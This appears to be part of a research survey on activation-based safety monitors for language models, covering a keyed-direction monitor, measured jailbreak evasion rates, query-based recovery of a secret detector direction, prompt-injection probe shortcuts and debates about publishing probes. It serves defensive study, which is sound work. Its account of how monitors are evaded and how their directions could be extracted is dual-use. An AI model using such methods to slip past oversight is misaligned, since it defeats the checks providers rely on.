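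To check a response, the provider averages the cosines over the response's tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The provider sets the threshold using harmless responses the model didn't see in training, so that, for example, 1% of them raise an alarm. The check takes one multiplication per coordinate for each token, whereas a text guard requires running a second language model to read and classify the conversation.

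### Why a guessed key is almost useless

An attacker who knows the whole method can choose another key, train their own watermarked model and practise on it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, their direction will be almost perpendicular to the provider's.

If u and w are random unit vectors in d dimensions, we can rotate the axes so that u is (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine between them is then w₁, the first coordinate of w. The squares of w's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so w₁² averages 1/d. The cosine averages zero, and its typical size is 1/√d.

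Aremu and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5-7B, where d is 3,584 and the typical cosine is about 0.017. A cosine beyond ±0.1 would be six standard deviations from zero and would occur about twice in a billion guesses. A prompt that moves an activation by 10 units along the attacker's direction moves it by only about 0.17 units along the provider's.

Two monitors with perpendicular directions can miss the same responses. The key determines where the signal appears in the activations, but whether it appears at all depends on what the model learned from the labelled examples, which can be the same for every key. A response unlike the harmful examples in training may produce a weak signal whichever key the provider drew.

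The fine-tuned weights also contain the secret direction. Training pushes harmful activations towards w and harmless ones away from it, so the difference between their means should have a large component along w. Someone with those weights could probably find the direction without the key. Aremu and colleagues exclude attackers who can see activations or gradients, so the method suits a closed service, including one built on an open model. It does not suit a model whose watermarked weights anyone can download.

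### How often attackers evade it

Aremu and colleagues measured the evasion rate, the share of harmful responses that a monitor misses when it raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. They compared the keyed monitor with an ordinary activation probe and two text guards, LlamaGuard and QwenGuard. The first row of the table covers harmful responses from a standard dataset, and the next four cover published families of attack that were not adapted to the monitor. In the last row, the attackers trained a surrogate of the monitor and adapted their attacks to it.

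| Test | Two text guards | Ordinary probe | Keyed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (no attack) | 0.20 and 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Jailbroken | 0.61 and 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| DeepInception | 0.77 and 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Multilingual | 0.39 and 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| AutoDAN | 0.88 and 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Attackers with a surrogate | 0.79 and 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.37 ± 0.11 |

The ordinary probe's evasion rate was 0.75 under AutoDAN, the most effective of the fixed attacks on the text guards. It rose to 0.93 when attackers could practise on a probe they had retrained themselves, as one would expect for a monitor without a key. The keyed monitor's rate in the same test was 0.37, less than half that of any other monitor.

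The gap between the two monitors is smaller if attackers can choose their method. AutoDAN evaded the keyed monitor 68% of the time, far more often than the attack designed with a surrogate. The surrogate attack may have wasted effort practising against the wrong key, or the two tests may have used prompts of different difficulty. Either way, an attacker who knows about the keyed monitor can ignore the key and use AutoDAN. The most successful attack on each monitor evaded the ordinary probe 93% of the time and the keyed one 68% of the time. The key still helps, but the gap is 25 percentage points instead of 56.

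The keyed monitor did worse than the ordinary probe on two of the tests. It missed 46% of harmful responses to the Jailbroken attacks, compared with 33% for the probe, and slightly more than the probe on BeaverTails. Some loss of accuracy isn't surprising, because a random direction has to acquire its meaning through fine-tuning, while a probe starts from whatever the model already represents. A provider worried mostly about unsophisticated attackers might do better with the ordinary probe.

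Evasion also varied by key, from 0.24 to 0.59, so a provider that drew a single key could end up with a monitor that misses more than half of these attacks. Aremu and colleagues took prompts that evaded the monitor under one of four keys and tried them under the others. The prompts worked less often, but some still succeeded, which the researchers attribute to responses that produce a weak signal under every key.

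One model can hold several keyed directions. In another experiment, Aremu and colleagues invented 20 people, trained a model to remember a secret about each, and gave each person a separate random direction. When the model revealed a secret, the monitor correctly identified whose it was about 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. With the threshold set to one false alarm in 10,000, it still caught about 80% of the disclosures. This task was easier than detecting harmfulness in general, because each direction stood for a narrow set of facts.

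### What it costs, and how firm the results are

Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model took about four hours on one graphics card. The revised paper reports losses of up to 2.2 points on standard benchmarks, while the March 2026 version reported a loss of 7.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The two versions also give different instruction-following scores for the original model, 0.60 and 0.77, so changes in the benchmark setup may explain part of the difference in reported losses.

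Detection also worked in Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. With the same training settings, their AUCs on BeaverTails were within two points of the Qwen models'. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its instruction-following score of 0.82.

There is no proof that a better attack would fail. The introduction to the March version claims that attackers without the key can't reliably evade detection, whatever their computing power, but the limitations section says the evidence is purely empirical. A Qwen guard model labeled where harmful content began, and a GPT model labeled which responses were harmful, so the monitor and the tests may share those models' errors.

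### If the attacker gets answers

The attackers in these tests could send unlimited prompts and read every reply, but they never learned whether the monitor had raised an alarm. Someone using a closed model that logs silently is in the same position. Nobody has tested the keyed monitor on a service that visibly blocks requests, so what follows is inferred from the query counts for linear classifiers and from older work on watermarks.

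Visible blocking would help an attacker even before they had learned anything about w. Suppose an attacker gets the model to produce three harmful responses, each with the same independent chance of escaping the monitor. If the service visibly blocks the responses it flags, the attacker needs only one to get through, whereas with silent logging all three must escape for the attacker to stay hidden.

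| Evasion rate | At least one of three escapes | All three escape |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 (keyed monitor, surrogate attack) | 75% | 5% |
| 0.68 (keyed monitor, AutoDAN) | 97% | 31% |
| 0.93 (ordinary probe, surrogate attack) | over 99% | 80% |

Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since similar prompts tend to succeed or fail together, but the table still shows how much of the keyed monitor's value comes from its silence. However, a silent monitor lets the harmful response through, so it can only help the provider act afterwards.

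The attacker could also try to recover the direction from the answers. If the key is random, they start with no information about it and would need about 36,000 yes-or-no answers for d = 3,584 (roughly ten per dimension), even if they could choose the activations freely. An attacker who can only send text would find this much harder, but could still train a text classifier to predict what gets blocked.

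Designers of image watermarks faced this problem long ago, since they often use a secret pattern and detect it by correlation, much as the keyed monitor does. El Choubassi and Moulin (2006), in *On the fundamental tradeoff between watermark detection performance and robustness*, report that an attacker with query access to such a detector generally needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the signal. Hiding the detector's boundary behind a secret matrix makes this harder, but *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) finds that an attacker can still recover it with roughly d² queries. For 3,584 dimensions, that would be about 13 million queries, which is a lot but not a cryptographic barrier.

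### Limiting what the answers reveal

A provider that has to block requests could limit how many each account can send. At 100 requests a day, collecting 36,000 answers would take one account about a year, and 100 accounts less than four days. About half of the answers in a bisection are alarms, so the attacker would also set off about 18,000 alarms. Barni, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues (2014), in *Are you threatening me?*, found that a watermark detector can identify systematic querying from a few observations. Spreading the requests over many accounts would presumably make this harder to detect.

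Rate limits protect the direction better than they protect any single response, because an attacker who needs only one success in three tries will rarely reach the limit. Choi, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, discuss a similar weakness in code watermarks. A short program may have only 10 to 30 places that carry the mark, so someone who can query the detector after each edit soon removes it. They suggest allowing about three queries per file, rejecting near-copies of earlier submissions and logging query patterns. They say these measures make an attack harder but don't guarantee security.

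Coarser answers slow an attacker in proportion to the information they withhold. If a service gave one verdict for every ten requests, an attacker would have to send at least ten times as many requests. Wording the monitor's block messages like the model's own refusals would also reduce what an attacker learns from each answer.

The provider could also change the detector so that its answers reveal less. In *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, El Choubassi and Moulin calculate how much accuracy this sacrifices in an example based on image statistics. Their detector can cut the information in each of the attacker's measurements almost eightfold by giving up about 6% of its error exponent, the rate at which its mistakes become rarer as the signal gets longer. A keyed monitor that already misses a third or more of harmful responses has less accuracy to give up.

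### Changing the key

Changing the key makes what an attacker has learned about the old direction nearly useless, because the new direction is almost perpendicular to it. If the provider changes keys before an attacker can collect many thousands of answers, the attacker never gets a precise estimate. An ordinary probe can't be protected this way, because retraining it on new examples changes the weights mostly in ways that don't affect its verdicts.

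A keyed direction can be replaced, as Kerckhoffs's standard requires, but much more slowly than a password. Each new key requires another round of fine-tuning, a new threshold and new tests of the whole model, because the fine-tuning could affect its other behaviour. Fine-tuning a small model takes only four hours on one graphics card, but the provider of a very large model might not want to repeat the process every week.

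Changing the key also doesn't fix failures that all keys share. Prompts that produce a weak signal under every key would still evade the monitor. A text classifier trained to predict which requests the service blocks would also remain mostly accurate, because the new monitor would be trained on the same labels and block mostly the same requests. Fixing these failures requires better training examples.

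### Monitoring that users can't see

Aremu and colleagues warn that a hidden monitor like theirs could enforce policies that users would dispute if they knew about them, and that it risks "opaque surveillance without clear disclosures". They argue that a provider also needs rules on transparency, due process and oversight, since the technique doesn't determine what to log or how to respond to an alarm.

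Kerckhoffs's principle removes part of this worry. The tests assume that attackers know how the monitor works, so a provider could tell users that it exists, what policy it enforces and how often it is wrong without weakening it. Individual alarms are harder to disclose. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a service that produced a million harmless responses a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them, and people can't contest a flag they never hear about. But notifying users also gives attackers the answers that the provider must withhold to keep the monitor secure. The provider might ease this conflict by notifying users only after it has changed the key, since the answers would then describe a direction no longer in use.

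## Does publishing safety directions help defenders more than attackers?

Publishing a safety direction gives the same information to people who want to evade a monitor and to people who want to improve it. So far, published methods, training data and tests seem to help defenders more than attackers, and outsiders have used them to find serious faults in probes. The exact weights and threshold of a probe in use seem to help attackers more, because outsiders can do much of their testing without them. No study cited here has measured both effects for the same probe, so this comparison combines evidence from different sources.

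### What people are worried about

The most direct argument against publishing a detector is that attackers can test their output against it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the example of Grover, a University of Washington model that writes fake news articles and comes with a detector for them. When Grover's developers used the detector to filter its articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector was then trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason against making a detector freely available.

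The argument for publishing is that other people can find faults and build better tools. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* expresses the hope that its findings will improve the defences of other leading models and lead to more research on probes.

An older dispute about interpretability research (the study of how models work inside) concerned a different danger, that publishing it could advance AI capabilities. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) asked researchers to keep work private if it could advance capabilities significantly, and to share it only among people who had promised not to use it that way. Soares didn't think the field was close to such insights yet, and accepted that secrecy would slow its growth.

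*The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (Hobbhahn, 2022) argues that many interpretability tools help safety more than capabilities. Someone who finds a dangerous mechanism in a model can act at once, for example by switching the model off, but using the same finding to build a better model takes further work. Hobbhahn still suggested sharing some results only with a select group.

Both posts were about faster AI progress, not about users evading a probe. A direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones would hardly help anyone build a more capable model, so Soares's reason for secrecy applies only weakly to probes.

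A commenter on Soares's post compares interpretability tools to early cars, which improved through thousands of small changes as people used them. If probes improve in the same way, keeping them secret would slow their improvement. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post warns that a future model may learn about any published tool from its training data and work out how to manipulate the tool. This would matter most for probes meant to detect the model's own deception.

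### Could attackers find it anyway?

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. It gives little help to attackers who could have found the information themselves or who couldn't use it. It helps most those who have enough skill to apply a finding but not enough to make it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone".

Publishing a safety direction mainly helps attackers who could use it but couldn't compute it themselves. There are few such attackers for refusal directions in open models, because anyone who can apply such a direction can usually compute it too. There could be many more for a probe trained on secret examples, such as one that detects weapons research. For a probe on a closed model there are almost none, because attackers can't compute the activations the probe uses.

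The form of a release also matters. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that ready-made code helps less skilled attackers most, since experts could write it themselves from the paper. This fits what happened with refusal. Modified models multiplied after a free tool reduced the work to one command.

Defensive knowledge also varies in how easily attackers can use it. At one extreme, knowledge about a weapon is of little use for defence. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, for example, doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. A probe is close to the other extreme, because a provider can use its score to flag text that looks harmful, and an attacker can use the same score to check whether a rewritten version would get through.

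Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to follow. This matters for probes because attackers can combine published directions. When Alpman and Altun averaged probes from several model families, the averaged probe substituted for more labelled examples on some tasks than a probe from a single family did. Each developer could correctly conclude that its own probe reveals little, and the combined releases could still give attackers a good general-purpose surrogate.

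### Can defenders act on it?

Outsiders have found faults that the usual tests of probes miss. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) examines probes meant to detect prompt injections in what an AI agent reads, such as emails. The study tested six open models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, an office workspace, Slack and a travel-booking service.

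The usual test compares moments when the agent has just read an injected instruction with other moments from the same conversations. The probes had a median AUC of 0.99 on this test. But the two kinds of moment also differ in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. A classifier using only seven numbers of this kind, and nothing from inside the model, had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98.

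Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. The median AUC fell to 0.87. They also made look-alikes by putting a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. When they added clean conversations and look-alikes to the training data, the probes raised far fewer false alarms. The table gives medians over the six models, with the probes at their default threshold.

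| Measure | Standard probe, familiar applications | Retrained probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Retrained probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, attacks against clean twins | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes flagged | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to a human reader flagged | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
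| Attacks without special formatting flagged | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The retrained probes also used a different fitting method, but this explains only part of the improvement. Probes fitted with the new method on the old data still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications.

These false alarms would add a lot of checking time, because a provider typically sends whatever a probe flags to a slower second check. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many second checks would be needed for a million results returned by an agent's tools, 1% of which carried an attack. In familiar applications, the standard probe would send about 315,000 results to the second check, and the retrained probe about 74,000. At one second per check, that would take 88 hours with the standard probe and 21 hours with the retrained one.

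*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports that probes for malicious intent rely heavily on vocabulary. When the researchers removed the most telling words, the probes' AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, far worse than guessing. Tsatsos's probes had a related fault. They often flagged harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

The developers might have found these faults without help. Shevlane and Dafoe note that large technology companies often have more expertise than outsiders and may be the most likely to make a discovery themselves. However, expertise helps less when the standard test can't detect the fault. Developers usually check a probe on examples that weren't used to train it, and this can't reveal a shortcut that works equally well on those examples and the training examples.

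Kale and Vishwanath used open models, a free benchmark and another team's openly licensed code for training probes. They didn't need the weights of anyone's production probe, so their work supports publishing methods and data much more strongly than publishing weights.

Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes across many of its products, but outsiders can't tell whether those probes have the same fault. To find out, they would need the probes' scores on matched pairs of conversations. Anthropic could give those scores to selected testers without publishing the weights.

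The legal scholar Swire, whose work Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, asked why open-source programmers publish their code while armies keep the locations of their land mines secret. Flaws in code are hard to hide, and programmers improve the code when they learn about its flaws. An army has little to learn from outsiders about where its mines are. A probe's method and training data are more like the code, because other researchers can improve them. Its threshold is more like a mine's location, because outsiders don't need the exact number to build a better probe.

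### Can the flaw be fixed?

People who find software flaws usually publish them after giving the vendor time to respond. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this tends to help defenders because vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates install it on most machines.

Locks are a useful contrast. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have required owners all over the world to change their locks by hand.

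Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research with a potential for misuse would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, mainly because many defences require people to change habits such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. That reason doesn't apply to a probe on a provider's own servers, because the provider can replace the probe for every user at once, as it can with software. It applies somewhat more to probes and steering vectors that people download, because each user has to install any correction.

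The comparison with software patches is weaker when it comes to how well a fix works. Unlike a good patch, retraining reduced one kind of error but sometimes increased another. In new applications, Kale and Vishwanath's retrained probes caught only 58% of the attacks without special formatting, while the standard probes caught 95%. The threshold also mattered. When it allowed false alarms on 1% of the new application's normal traffic, the standard probes caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent and the retrained ones 74%. Even in familiar applications, the retrained probes flagged 49% of harmless notices that used attack formats missing from the new look-alikes.

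Some weaknesses have no known fix. When a language model rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the Gemini team's selected probe missed 42% of them. Three Gemini models used as classifiers missed between 21% and 42%, so the problem isn't limited to probes. The team says its techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence. A weakness like this is more like the master keys than a software bug. Publishing it warns other developers, but attackers can keep using it until someone finds a fix.

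The danger of disclosing a fault also depends on which kind of mistake the probe makes. False alarms waste the provider's money and annoy users, but attackers gain less from learning about them than from learning about missed attacks. Kale and Vishwanath acknowledge that an attacker could place injections where a probe that relies on shortcuts would miss them. The finding about telltale words could help attackers too, although rewording an attack is probably one of the first things anyone would try against a filter.

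A developer could publish a probe's false-alarm rates immediately but withhold details of missed attacks until it has retrained the probe. Software companies similarly withhold details of security flaws until they have a fix, but for probes the delay only makes sense when retraining can fix the fault.

### How much is secrecy worth?

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) studied a very small disclosure, namely whether a model has any defence. They worked with image classifiers, which an attacker can often fool with changes too small for people to notice. In their setting, the attacker can't query the target and has to prepare the image on a surrogate model. The attacker chooses a surrogate with or without a defence, and the defender makes the same choice for the target.

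Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks on 181 models, using two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On average, the attacks worked better when the surrogate matched the target. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images that the target mislabelled under one of the attacks. A higher percentage means the attack was more successful.

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
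|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender must reveal its choice first, the attacker picks the higher number in that column. The defender then faces 58.16% without a defence and 36.41% with one, so it uses the defence. Economists call this a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game.

If both sides choose at the same time, the defender can do slightly better by being unpredictable. Undefended models make fewer mistakes on ordinary images (24% compared with 28%), and they also do a little better against an attacker who has prepared for a defended one. Suppose the defender uses an undefended model with probability q. The expected percentages are then:

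undefended surrogate: 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q)
defended surrogate: 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

The defender does best by making these equal, so that the attacker gains nothing by picking one option over the other. This gives q = 6.40/29.72, or 21.5%, and the target mislabels 36.07% of the images. Having to reveal the choice raises that rate by 0.34 percentage points, to 36.41%.

Fenaux and colleagues repeated this for all nine attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Revealing the choice hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the defender lost nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

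These losses are small compared with the benefit of the defence itself. In the example, defending the model lowers the percentage from 58.16 to 36.41, almost 22 points, when the attacker knows the choice. Keeping the choice secret lowers it by another third of a point.

The harm from openness also depends on assuming that the defender must commit to one fixed choice and announce it. If the defender instead announced the 21.5% odds and kept each draw secret, the target would mislabel 36.07% of images whichever surrogate the attacker used, and openness would do no harm. If the defender announced every draw, the attacker could match each one, and the average error rate would rise to 0.215 × 58.16 + 0.785 × 36.41, or about 41.1%. As with a keyed direction, the defender can make the policy public if the random choice stays secret.

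A provider could apply this to probes by publishing several and hiding which one checks each request. Hiding the choice would help only if the probes missed different texts. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that mixing very different defences would bring larger gains than their simple choice between defended and undefended models, but they didn't test it.

Hiding whether a defence exists can matter more against attackers who guess wrong. On CIFAR-10, the same attack raised the error rate of defended models by 17.2 points when the attacker used a defended surrogate, and by 3.4 points when the surrogate was undefended. But an attacker who expects a defence will prepare for it. Google has publicly described its probes, so attackers have no reason to assume that Gemini lacks one.

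The study is limited evidence about publishing a probe. It covers only images and attackers who never query the target. The attacker learns whether a defence exists but not its weights, and disclosing those could do far more damage. The game also leaves out the main reason for publishing, which is that people can use the disclosure to find or repair faults. The result shows that even a minor disclosure can weaken security, but not whether the benefits would outweigh the harm.

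### What developers release

Google publishes methods for its closed models and collections of directions for its open ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives the probe designs, the training settings and pseudocode for two designs that an automated search found. It also gives the rule for choosing thresholds, which counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

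A reader could use the published probe designs to train similar probes on another model, but wouldn't get the weights of the probes that run in Gemini. The researchers trained those probes on internal data, including attacks that cybersecurity experts had selected and labelled. They also tested the designs on Gemma-2 9B, an open model, using public datasets, and invited others to build on that part of the work.

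Google held back much less in its release for the open Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The largest SAEs have about a million features. The release also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate a step of the model's computation instead of rebuilding its activations. It covers both the base and chat-tuned versions of each model, so outsiders don't have to rely on SAEs trained on the base model working on the chat-tuned one.

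The licence lets anyone reuse the weights if they credit the source. McDougall and colleagues say good outside research with the first Gemma Scope encouraged them to publish more, and they want to help people study complex and potentially harmful behaviours. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that fundamental research on tools like SAEs is now a lower priority for the team. Outsiders may have to do a good deal of the work if the tools are to improve much further.

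Goodfire's releases are more selective. The open SAEs it announced in January 2025 leave out the features it considered harmful. Its hosted service filters out features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, according to its December 2024 safety policy. The company also filters user inputs and model outputs, and evaluates each researcher's request for the missing features.

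This arrangement makes misuse less convenient, but it also removes the features that safety researchers have most reason to test. Goodfire can give approved people access to these features on request, but people have less reason to request a feature if they don't yet know it has a fault. A request system is therefore likely to miss some accidental discoveries that a fully public release allows.
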